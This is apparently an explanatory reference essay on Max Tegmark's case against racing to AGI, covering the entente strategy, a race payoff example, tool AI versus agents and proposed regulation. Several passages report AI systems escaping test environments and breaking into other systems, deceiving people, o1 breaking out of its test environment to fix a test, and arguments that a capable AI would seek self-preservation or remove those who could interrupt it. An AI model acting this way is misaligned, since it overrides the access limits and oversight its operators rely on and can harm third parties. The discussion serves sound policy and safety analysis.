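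Some people doubted that large language models could improve themselves quickly. Tegmark replied that Good never assumed the design would stay the same. Humans multiplied their ability to process information by inventing printing, universities and computers rather than by growing bigger brains. An AGI could likewise look for better designs. Tegmark was sure they exist, because Einstein's brain was better at physics than GPT-4 yet learned from far less data and ran on 12 watts.

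The Einstein comparison shows that there is a lot of room for improvement, but not that an AGI would find the improvements quickly. By 2026 there was more direct evidence about speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought developers should pursue this process very carefully, "if at all". Tegmark wanted to forbid it, and in July he told Democracy Now! in *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* that there had to be a red line against recursive self-improvement.

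People who want to win the race also need to assume, as Tegmark does, that AI could improve rapidly. A lead of a few months matters a great deal only if the leader's AI then pulls away from everyone else's, since rivals would soon catch up if progress were slow. So the two sides mostly agree about how fast AI could improve, but disagree about whether the leader could stay in control of it.

### Control in time

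In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark described two traditional ways to make a superintelligence safe. One was to find a way to control something much smarter than people, perhaps using mathematical proofs about its behaviour. The other was to make control unnecessary by giving it goals that serve humanity and that it would keep as it repeatedly redesigned itself. He considered it highly unlikely that anyone would manage either in time. Engineers built flying machines before they could build mechanical birds, and they were likewise building thinking machines without understanding brains. He said his argument didn't depend on the date of AGI, only on AGI arriving before people could control it.

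Tegmark accused companies of making the problem look easier by redefining it. Much of the work they call alignment trains chatbots not to produce slurs or instructions for bioweapons. He compared this to training a hard-core Nazi never to reveal his views, which might only produce a deceptive Nazi. He added that many AI systems had already been caught deceiving people. A reader who checked the cases he cited replied under the essay that only two supported him. In some of the others, the developers had never tried to prevent deception, or were testing what a model could do.

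Tegmark also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with long-term memory, databases and tools for running code. In 2024 there was hardly any research on controlling such combinations. He was right about the direction, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are agents of this kind.

He challenged anyone who disagreed with him to publish a plan for controlling such a system. He wrote that any company that says it has a plan but must hide it from competitors is lying, because a company that loses the race would much rather see the winner keep control than see machines take over. But a company that expects to win has little reason to think about what happens if it loses, and a detailed plan might reveal how its models work. Tegmark's claim that nobody has produced a convincing plan is stronger. Still, the lack of a plan doesn't show how long it will take to find one, and in 2023 he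 had told Lex Fridman he was quite confident that people could solve the problem if they slowed down.

### The entente strategy

Tegmark wrote *The Hopium Wars* against a plan, then gaining support in Washington, for the United States and its allies to build powerful AI first and use their lead to set the terms for everyone else. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called this the "entente strategy", as did the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the American government. Tegmark wrote that other people privately called it "crush China".

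Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for American leadership in June 2024, in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thought that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that free countries might never recover if a dictatorship got it first. He also worried about controlling superintelligence, and saw a large lead as part of the solution. It would let the leading developer stop for some months at the most dangerous moment and work on safety without being overtaken. He therefore wanted American laboratories to protect their secrets from Chinese spies much better than they did. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he argued, it could offer China a deal.

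Amodei set out his version that October in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Tegmark quotes at length. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, expand quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. As the carrot, it would share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. More and more countries would join, until even the worst adversaries were better off accepting the bargain than fighting a superior enemy. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

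Tegmark thought the strategy was more likely to lead to an eternal *1984* with a nonhuman Big Brother. He argued that if the West races, China will almost certainly race too, and both will neglect safety to win. He noted that Amodei and Aschenbrenner both accepted that machines smarter than people could take over the Earth, and differed from him only in predicting that people would stay in control. He also hinted that the strategy was convenient for companies that wanted to avoid regulation.

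Tegmark's reply deals with only part of the plan. He says almost nothing about cutting off a rival's chips, which can lengthen a lead without making the leader hurry. If export controls gave the democracies a lead of several years, the democracies could use some of that time to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner proposed. Whether that would be enough depends on how long the control problem takes to solve. Amodei said the advantage might be only temporary, and in 2022 Tegmark thought the problem could take decades.

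### A worked example

The following example, which uses this reference's own numbers, illustrates how dangerous a race must be before it makes sense to stop. Two developers each decide whether to race or stop. If one wins the race and keeps control, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. If both stop, each gets 3. If either loses control, both get −100. When both race, each wins half the time.

If whoever builds AGI has a 2 per cent chance of losing control of it, a developer that races alone has an average payoff of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. If both race, the wins and losses cancel out, leaving only the 2 per cent chance of disaster, worth −2. The table gives one developer's average payoff in each situation for three assumed levels of risk.

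| What the two developers do | 2% risk | 20% risk | 20% if one races, 40% if both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival stops | 7.8 | −12 | −12 |
| Both stop | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | −2 | −20 | −40 |
| It stops, the rival races | −11.8 | −28 | −28 |

At 2 per cent, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A developer that races gets 7.8 instead of 3 if the rival stops, and −2 instead of −11.8 if the rival races. So both developers race and get −2 each, although they would get 3 each if they agreed to stop and neither broke the agreement. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the sort of trap that Tegmark had called Moloch.

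At 20 per cent, nobody gains by breaking an agreement to stop, since racing alone now brings −12. But if the rival is racing anyway, racing (−20) is still better than stopping (−28), because stopping doesn't remove the danger that the rival creates. Each developer should stop only if it expects the other to stop as well, so they most need a way to check on each other.

In the last column, a developer racing alone runs a 20 per cent risk, and two racing developers run a 40 per cent risk because competition makes them careless. Stopping is now better whatever the rival does. A developer who stops gets 3 rather than −12 if the rival also stops, and −28 rather than −40 if the rival races.

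Tegmark likes to quote the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a computer works out that "the only winning move is not to play". For a developer acting alone, that is true only in the last case. A higher probability of disaster doesn't by itself make stopping the right choice. If the risk is the same with one racer as with two, joining a rival's race is always better than staying out, even when disaster is 90 per cent likely, because a small chance of winning is better than none. If one racer creates a 20 per cent risk, a second has to add more than 8 percentage points before a developer does better by stopping while its rival races. One of Tegmark's readers made a similar point, writing that the winning move is agreement, which is quite different from not playing.

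The slogan therefore needs one premise about how likely a loss of control is and another about whether racing makes it more likely. With these payoffs, a developer whose rival has stopped should stop too only if the risk is above about 6.4 per cent. Tegmark argues at length that the probability is high. He gives less evidence that racing raises it, but what he has is fairly good. AI companies spend far less on safety than on making their systems more capable, and many members of their safety teams have resigned and complained about this. In the Time essay he also repeated his complaint that the industry had ignored safety researchers' warnings, including one against starting an arms race.

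The payoffs are open to dispute too. Another reader thought the crux was whether losing control is worse than living under a dictatorship forever. If the two are equally bad, a rival's win scores −100 instead of −10. Then, against a rival who races, racing (−67) is better than stopping (−100) even in the last case. At the other extreme, some people don't mind being replaced by machines. In *The Hopium Wars* Tegmark quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who asked why the smartest shouldn't become powerful, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI "gloriously, inherently uncontrollable". For them, −100 is much too low. Tegmark calls this an anti-human agenda and says that all of humanity should have a say. At Web Summit he said he was on "Team human" and would fight for his one-year-old son's right to a meaningful future, according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI*.

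The value of 3 for stopping might be too low, because Tegmark thought that tool AI, which people can control, would provide nearly all the benefits and that AGI was worth waiting another couple of decades for.

### How likely is disaster?

In the Time essay, Tegmark cited a 2022 survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. The figure is uncertain because most of the researchers invited never replied, and the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their power. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports a similar estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. Franzen was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

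If the risk in the worked example were 10 per cent, each developer should still stop if the other stops and race if the other races, as at 20 per cent. The comparison is loose, because neither the researchers nor Hubinger were estimating the risk of one particular race. But it suggests that someone can take these numbers seriously and still conclude that stopping alone would be a mistake.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objected to treating the risk as a fixed probability. He argued that it depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. In the example, if care reduces a lone developer's risk from 20 to 5 per cent, going ahead is worth 4.5, which is more than the 3 it would get if both stopped. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing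 the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that things will go well if everyone does their job. If the risk depends on care, it also depends on haste, which is why Tegmark objects to racing.

Amodei had by then come some way towards the same view. Semafor reported that in January 2026 he was still saying democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he also complained that some of the least sensible voices in the debate had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. By September he thought companies must slow down. He proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments coordinate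 with authoritarian ones as far as possible. He did not want anyone to halt training, and he thought this plan would preserve America's lead.

Amodei still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense. Models then were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone significantly, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right about the research, though a pause might still have been useful as practice.

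His proposal drew criticism from both sides. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and doubted that the industry should police itself. Altman and Musk, who run two of Anthropic's rivals, had responded favourably to the plan. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with President Trump that winning was what counted.

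In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard, a writer on education and AI, agreed with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asked how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, allies and engineers. He also asked why, if AI becomes so powerful that none of those things matter, we should assume that the United States would still control it. This question is hard for supporters of the entente strategy because the more decisive they expect AI to be, the more they are relying on their ability to control it.

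### Would Washington and Beijing stop?

Tegmark expected the American and Chinese governments to act without waiting for each other. In *The Hopium Wars* he observed that countries regulate medicines and aircraft for their own sake, and he expected them to treat AI the same way. Since no company could show that its AGI was safe, national standards would keep AGI off the market and block risky development too. At Web Summit he said the two countries would then start to worry about North Korea or some other country building AGI, and would push the rest of the world to sign a moratorium until somebody had solved the control problem.

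He was especially confident about China, as he had been in 2023. On the Lisbon panel, he said of its government, "They like their power." As examples of its restraint, he told Democracy Now! in 2026 that it had cracked down on AI girlfriends a few weeks earlier and required labels on AI-generated content. He added that Leonid Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter hadn't trusted each other much either, but still made deals about nuclear weapons because neither wanted nuclear war.

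These examples only partly support his argument. A government that makes companies label their videos is willing to regulate products, but it may still refuse to give up a technology it considers vital. It might also stop private companies from building AGI and then build it itself. Brezhnev and Carter agreed to limit the number of missiles and bombers, which satellites could count, and both countries kept thousands of warheads. A training run is harder to see than a missile silo, and Max Hodak, an entrepreneur, said in November 2026 that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*).

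An appeal to self-interest also persuades only people who believe the danger is real. A government that expects to keep control thinks it is playing the 2 per cent game, in which it should race. Trump said in July 2026 that "Whoever wins with AI is going to win", although he also said his administration was looking at controls. Tegmark replied on Democracy Now! that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose and take the rest of the world with them. PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) reports that Trump met technology executives at the end of September and said the United States must not lose its lead over China.

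A few days later, though, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States would propose a system with China for warning about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). A warning system would not stop anyone from building AI, but it would give each side a little more information about the other, which the two developers lacked at 20 per cent. So far, the two governments have behaved as if they shared an interest in avoiding accidents, which falls far short of a shared interest in stopping.

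### Rogue AI or human error?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its experimental AI agents had escaped from a controlled test and broken into other companies' systems. Tegmark called this a "canary in the coal mine". He said the incident hadn't caused enormous harm, but it showed that people could no longer think of AI as chatbots that wait for questions.

He debated the incident that autumn in a New York Post video with Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who used to run the Allen Institute for AI. They disagreed about whether it showed rogue AI or human error. Etzioni (2026) writes in *Where I agree with AI ‘doomer’ Max Tegmark* that they agreed that companies could not regulate themselves and that AI systems should have only the access they need.

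Nine years earlier, the Seattle radio station KUOW had interviewed the two men together as experts with a more optimistic view of AI. "We really have to have more focus on the upside," Tegmark said. Etzioni said that people were really afraid and shouldn't be.

Etzioni's views have changed much less since then. In 2014 he argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with autonomy, and said that expecting AI to pursue its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations (UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014)). The comparison fits poorly now that companies sell agents that decide for themselves how to carry out a task. His more recent position, in *Murphy's Law of AI*, is stronger. He wrote that the break-ins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that summer were entirely predictable,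 and that developers should limit what an agent can access because better alignment wouldn't prevent the next one.

Other critics also preferred to blame people. In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) dislikes the phrase "going rogue" because it excuses the companies that give the instructions. He compares such systems to genies, which do what someone asked in a way that nobody wanted. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) looked for a position between those of the cybersecurity experts and the AI safety researchers, many of whom saw the incident as a crisis for alignment.

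The "rogue AI" and "human error" explanations are compatible. By Tegmark's own account, the agents were trying to accomplish a task that OpenAI had given them, so they didn't need purposes of their own to do something their makers never wanted. He, Russell and Dewey had illustrated this problem in 2015 with the robot vacuum cleaner. OpenAI's staff made mistakes in setting up the test, and the agents exploited those mistakes. Accepting the charge of human error might have helped Tegmark, since people make more mistakes when they hurry, and his case against racing depends on that.

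Tegmark's argument depends on whether better precautions would be enough. If Etzioni is right, developers can prevent a loss of control by limiting their systems' access, as engineers do with other dangerous machines. This should help a great deal with the agents of 2026. It is much less certain to work against a superintelligence, for the reason Tegmark gave in *Life 3.0* when he imagined kindergartners trying to guard an adult. Limiting access also makes agents less useful to customers, who buy them to work with their email, money and files.

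The incident is good evidence that a leading company failed to control the systems it had, and weaker evidence about AGI. People could still stop the agents and investigate them afterwards, so they had not lost control in the sense that matters for a suicide race. Amodei thought that a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe, and that in 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. Tegmark's own Future of Life Institute gave its November podcast with him a blunter title, *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*.

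### Superintelligence as a new species

Tegmark had spoken of a "digital species" at Web Summit in 2024, and in 2026 he made the idea central to his case. On Democracy Now! he asked viewers to imagine a zoo, where humans aren't the ones in the cages because the smarter species tends to dominate. In October he told the physicist and podcast host Brian Keating why he thinks superintelligence would be a species and not only a tool, as InternetUA reported in Ukrainian in *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026). He said that a species is something that can preserve its complexity and copy itself, and that AI can obviously copy itself. He added that robots smarter and stronger than people could clear land, build factories and make more robots.

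This is nearly the definition of life he used in *Life 3.0*, where he let readers decide whether they liked the prospect of such machines. Now he asked Keating's audience whether humans would still be in charge of the Earth afterwards and, if not, why they should agree to that.

Like his 2015 comparison with ants, Tegmark's argument doesn't require the machines to hate anyone. If robots decided to cover California with data centres and residents resisted the demolition of their houses, the robots might treat them as an obstacle and call their own response self-defence. Tegmark complained that people who say humans will always be in charge never explain how they would control billions of machines that think faster than humans and share what they learn almost instantly.

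A computer worm is also a species by Tegmark's definition, because it copies itself and keeps its structure. But copying alone doesn't give a machine a drive to survive or dominate. Animals have such drives because evolution favoured ancestors that had them, whereas an AI gets its goals from training. Tegmark has a better, older argument that almost any goal gives a very capable machine a reason to preserve itself, and it applies equally if superintelligence is a tool.

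The word "species" also encourages people to see more in today's systems than may be there. Tegmark told Keating that the agents in the OpenAI incident had cooperated, suspected one another of cheating and come into conflict, which he took as a sign of complex social behaviour. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the same agents as a series of secret AI civilisations, an account the neuroscientist Anil Seth called "dangerously misleading". Marcus (2026) agreed with Seth in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth accepted that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that developers needed much better tests, but he objected to Patel's language, and much of his objection also applies to Tegmark's.

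## Tool AI as the alternative to AGI

Tegmark thinks people can keep AI without creating a smarter species. He wants companies to build tool AI, which he defined in *The Hopium Wars* as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". He would have them go "full steam ahead" with every tool that meets national safety standards, and leave AGI until somebody knows how to control it. FLI's October 2025 statement on superintelligence also begins by praising AI tools. A world that followed this plan would look a little like the Gatekeeper scenario in *Life 3.0*, with capable machines and no superintelligence, except that governments would have to enforce the limit themselves.

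### What tools could do

"Tool AI just won the Nobel Prize," Tegmark wrote in October 2024. He meant AlphaFold, for which Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind had received half of the chemistry prize. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drug molecules will bind to it. Working out the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold has no other abilities, so there is no risk of it taking over.

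Tegmark's other examples are more speculative. He expects tools to cut road deaths by driving cars, speed up the development of cleaner energy, fit lessons to each student and produce more goods more cheaply. None of these goals obviously requires a machine that can do every job, though a stable climate depends on a lot besides software. He also counts today's military AI as tool AI, because officers don't want to lose control of their weapons.

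Aguirre (2025), another of FLI's founders, makes a fuller case for tools in his long essay *Keep the Future Human*. He writes that his opinions are compatible with FLI's official position but don't represent it, and he thanks Tegmark for comments on the draft. He argues that better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, because human nuclear physicists already exist and would be glad to have better tools. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth even if nobody ever trained a larger one.

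Aguirre admits that cures for some diseases would come later without AGI, and calls this a real drawback. But people can still build AGI after waiting, and they can't undo a loss of control over it. He adds that almost everyone will still be around to enjoy the benefits, but about 60 million people die every year, and Tegmark was prepared to wait another couple of decades. How much the delay matters depends on how many of those people AGI would have saved and tools would not. It matters more to someone with an incurable disease than to a healthy forty-year-old.

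In Lisbon in 2024, Tegmark asked his audience who wanted AI to help cure diseases, and many people raised their hands. He then asked who wanted AI that would make humans economically obsolete and replace them, and Nextgov reported that he couldn't see a single hand. People who agree on these outcomes can still disagree about whether the same technology will lead to both. Tegmark said it needn't. He said nobody would believe someone who claimed that vaccines were possible only if human cloning stayed unregulated.

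### Karnofsky's proposal and Bostrom's reply

The idea of tool AI is more than a decade older than Tegmark's campaign for it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed it in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the organisation that later became Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought its researchers took for granted that a very capable AI would be an agent, a system that acts in the world to achieve its goals.

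Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, and the driver can choose another. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a reprint of this part of the critique, explains that tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would do best by some measure, given the data they have. A tool then reports the result in a form people can understand, while an agent carries out the action. In nearly all existing software, programmers could separate the calculation from the action. Karnofsky therefore expected that they could also build an AGI that only gave advice.

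Karnofsky had answers to the main worries about tool AI. If a tool needed more data, it could specify what to collect and why, and people could collect it. If people used a tool to improve itself, they could stop after a fixed number of rounds and have a better tool. Some people might still build agents to gain power over their rivals. Karnofsky thought that anyone that reckless would also ignore theories of safe AI, so security measures would be needed to stop them.

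Nick Bostrom replied in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that to answer a really hard question, a program has to search an enormous number of possible solutions and may need to plan the search. It might find that the best plan begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt it. He concluded that the safety of a tool "may be illusory", and that programmers would do better to build an agent openly, because they could more easily see which goals determined its behaviour. The essayist Gwern Branwen quotes the main passages in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016.

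Bostrom's scenario only works if something carries out the plan. A program that can only print text can't buy computers itself, but people can follow its plan and buy them. One reader of Karnofsky's post pointed out that driving directions are easy to check, whereas the most valuable advice from an AGI would be long, complicated plans that nobody fully understood. Gwern adds that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers. Karnofsky's proposal therefore gets riskier as the answers become more useful.

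Tegmark changed Karnofsky's proposal in several ways. Karnofsky's tool might be an AGI but never acts, whereas Tegmark's can drive a car or guide a missile, so long as people control it. Tegmark thinks nobody should build AGI until they know how to control it. He also claims that tools will provide nearly all the benefits of AGI, so people would lose little by waiting. He wants governments to enforce the limit, an idea Karnofsky had mentioned only briefly.

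Tegmark, however, defines a tool as something people can control, so tools are safe from loss of control by definition. This definition doesn't help a regulator decide whether a new system is a tool. If researchers solved the control problem, AGI would count as tool AI even if its abilities stayed the same.

### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre comes closer to a usable test by looking at autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he takes the initials AGI to stand for these three properties. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. It is strongly general if it can do a wide range of things that nobody specifically trained it to do, and can learn new ones. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range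 of tasks.

Aguirre thinks the most acute danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. An expert system without autonomy needs a person to act on its output. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only on the road. A general, autonomous system that is bad at its work will usually fail before it does serious harm. Until recently, only humans had all three to a high degree. A machine that had them could replace people entirely, including those meant to supervise it.

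AlphaFold is an expert at one task, with no autonomy or generality, so under Aguirre's proposed rules its developers could train it freely. Depending on its use, they might need to show that it was safe before releasing it. He would probably treat an expert system for virology more strictly, even if it were just as narrow and passive, because someone could use it to design a disease. His test is mainly about systems that escape human control, and it is worse at identifying those that help people do harm.

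A chatbot that only answers questions is a harder case. Aguirre rates GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert. The best chatbots of 2026 are much more capable, so they are both general and expert. They may also count as autonomous, because he includes systems that people can easily make autonomous. A programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent with a short program that gives it a goal, runs whatever command it produces, shows it the result and asks for the next command.

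People tried this with GPT-4 in 2023, but it made too many mistakes to be much use. Aguirre points out that a system has to get each step right 97 per cent of the time to complete a 20-step task about half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). If its error rate falls from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent a step, it can complete a task of about 200 steps roughly as often, assuming that the errors are independent and it never corrects one. So a developer who only wants more accurate answers also gets a model that can work alone for ten times as long. In a footnote, Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing any one of his three properties tends to increase the other two.

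A 2026 coding agent that works for hours with internet access has all three properties. It is general, though its maker might claim it is narrow because it only writes software. The model inside it can usually discuss law and medicine too, and an agent that can write and run any program can do most things a computer can do.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | What Aguirre would require |
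|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | Nothing before training; perhaps a safety case before release |
| A 2026 chatbot that only answers questions | Weak, unless people can easily turn it into an agent | Strong | Strong | Registration before training; an approved safety case and independent audits before release |
| A 2026 coding agent with internet access | Strong | Strong | Strong | An approved safety plan before training; guaranteed limits on the risk, and an off-switch nobody can remove, before release |

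A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The coding agent falls into the strictest category short of a ban. It isn't a full AGI by Aguirre's definition, which requires a system to equal or beat top human experts at essentially every cognitive task, but he wanted regulators to take enormous care with systems approaching that level. If his rules had been in force, companies would have needed permission to train the models behind some of their most useful products.

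### Approval before release

Tegmark's plan for regulating AI is similar but less detailed. He had proposed an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration in 2023, and in *The Hopium Wars* he explained how its standards might work. They would be stricter for products that could do more harm, just as governments barely regulate hammers but strictly control fentanyl. A company that wanted to sell a riskier system would first have to prove that it met the standard. Until someone proved this for AGI, its release would be "paused" in the same sense as sales of a medicine that regulators haven't yet approved. Companies would then have a good reason to work on control, since whoever solved it could make a fortune.

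He wants the standards to be quantitative. The makers of a medicine must measure how often it works and how often it causes side effects. Tegmark says a jet engine's risk of failure has to be below 0.0001 per cent per hour, and a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown below 0.0001 per cent per year. He would require similar figures for AGI. As with experiments on dangerous viruses, the standards would cover the development of a potentially uncontrollable AGI as well as its release.

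The comparison with medicines works best for harms to individual users. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) applies it to these harms, demanding that companies test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. Researchers could measure that in a trial comparing users with non-users. In a poll for the declaration, 74 per cent agreed that chatbots should undergo such tests, much as drugs do. According to TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, Tegmark sees child safety as the most promising way to establish testing before release, which governments could later extend to other dangers.

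Extending it to loss of control would be much harder. To be 95 per cent sure that something fails less than once in a million hours, engineers need to observe it for about three million hours without a failure. They can do this with jet engines because there are thousands of them, and one that fails on a test stand doesn't endanger the others. Nobody can run a superintelligence for three million hours to find out whether it escapes. Aguirre says that a guarantee should consist of a number and a reason to believe it, and for AGI the reason would have to come from theory. Tegmark hopes for provably safe AI, in which people specify what a tool must do, and an AI they don't trust writes both the code and a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification. Checking such a proof is much easier than finding one.

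Without such a proof, requiring quantitative guarantees would amount to banning AGI. Tegmark would probably accept that, since he thinks a company that can't give such guarantees shouldn't be building AGI. But the comparison with medicines makes the plan seem more routine than it is, because a drug company knows in advance which trial it has to run and what result would satisfy the regulator, and an AI company would know neither.

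Aguirre worried that a new agency would take too long to set up. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. In the meantime, he would make companies strictly liable for harm from any system with all three properties, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Victims could claim full damages from any company involved, and executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. He would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times what GPT-4 probably took, until countries agreed to raise the limit.

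### Why tools turn into agents

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which calculates a route and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern argued that people would rather be at their destination than have directions to it, and that an investor would rather have profits than excellent advice on which shares to buy. He therefore expected customers to prefer agents to tools unless the agents were considerably worse.

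Keeping a person involved also limits how much anyone can gain from faster machines. Suppose a trading program takes one second to choose a trade and a human takes another second to approve it. Even if engineers cut the program's time to nothing, the process will only be twice as fast. A competitor that removes the human can keep getting faster, and the temptation to do so grows with every improvement in the software. Gwern describes how human involvement became a limitation in "advanced chess", in which people and computers play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of the humans' mistakes.

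A system administrator described the same progression, driven by convenience rather than a race for power, in a comment on Karnofsky's post. When he needs to get something done, he first writes a program that answers a question. Once its answers are reliable, he lets it act on them with as little human input as possible, so that it stops interrupting his other work.

Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human had reached. A system that can only study a fixed dataset cannot do this. An agent can also do a tool's job by giving its answer and taking no action, so in principle it should never do worse.

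The argument about intelligence has held up less clearly than the one about customers. The language models that followed Gwern's essay learned most of what they knew by predicting fixed collections of text, without acting on anything, and they became very capable. But their developers then trained them further by rewarding good answers, and the systems that Aguirre counts as expert at reasoning relied more heavily on this further training. Passively acquired knowledge can also make the agent problem worse. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that language models which are harmless as tools will give a sudden boost to any agent that uses them. Developing general tools at full speed may therefore bring the dangerous systems closer.

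Others have defended Bostrom's worry that tools might become agents without anyone intending it. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on LessWrong, imagines asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources available. The AI itself may be the most useful of those resources, so the best plan could well be to use it as an agent. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers can't make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training a system to succeed at harder problems tends to make it more driven. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

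Tegmark can answer Gwern more easily than Yudkowsky and Soares. Customers might also prefer medicines that reach the market without years of trials, but governments don't leave that decision to the market. If every company must meet the same standard, none loses business to a more reckless competitor, and Aguirre's liability rules would make the reckless product more expensive. Gwern allowed that regulation might slow or stop the spread of agents, although he thought the pressure toward them would always exist. But a law doesn't help if developers try to build a compliant tool and unknowingly build something else. Tegmark's proposal therefore depends on reliable tests of what a system will do, which companies don't yet have.

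### General models and the wording of a law

AlphaFold is a convenient example for Tegmark because it is very useful and very narrow. In 2019 many people expected most AI to be like that. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI would consist of many separate services rather than a single mind with its own goals. *Book Review* (2019), a summary on the blog Slate Star Codex, explained that Google Translate and AlphaGo were different systems, and that there was no reason to write one program that both translated and played Go.

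A few years later, companies had a strong reason to build a single system for many purposes. A large language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, and developers often make specialised products by adapting one instead of starting from scratch. Even some narrow tasks need wide knowledge. Aguirre gives the example of driving, which is usually fairly easy but takes a great deal of understanding of the world to do safely. Bostrom had predicted that special-purpose programs could never keep up with all the varied and changing jobs in a modern economy.

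Aguirre accepts this and includes general models in his version of tool AI, provided they are no better than an ordinary person at most tasks. Developers could then give them superhuman skill in one field, or combine several limited systems so that people could follow what each one does. This is a sensible design, but by 2026 the best general models were already well above that level. At Web Summit, Tegmark looked forward to "ever more powerful AI tools that do what we want". If those tools are general models, making them more powerful brings them closer to the systems he wants to stop.

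Legislators would also have to put all this into legal language. Aguirre knows that lawyers could dispute the meaning of his terms, such as "significant human oversight" and "easily". His limit on computing power is much more precise, but it would soon be out of date. He cites a study that found that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI improved at that rate, a system that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in five years, which is less than GPT-4 took.

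A law can work even if its terms are vague. Judges have long decided what counts as reasonable care, and drug regulators decide whether a medicine is safe enough without an exact definition of "safe". Under Aguirre's proposal, the company has to show that its system is narrow or passive, so any doubt would mostly count against the company. The drawback is that a small group of officials would have great power over an industry, and large companies with many lawyers would find it easier to deal with them than small companies would.

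### Agents on sale in 2026

In 2025 Aguirre told an interviewer that most AI systems still "sit there until you ask them to do something", according to TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*. By 2026 all the leading AI companies were selling agents. Customers wanted them, as Gwern had predicted, and were letting them write and run code, browse the internet, answer email and spend money.

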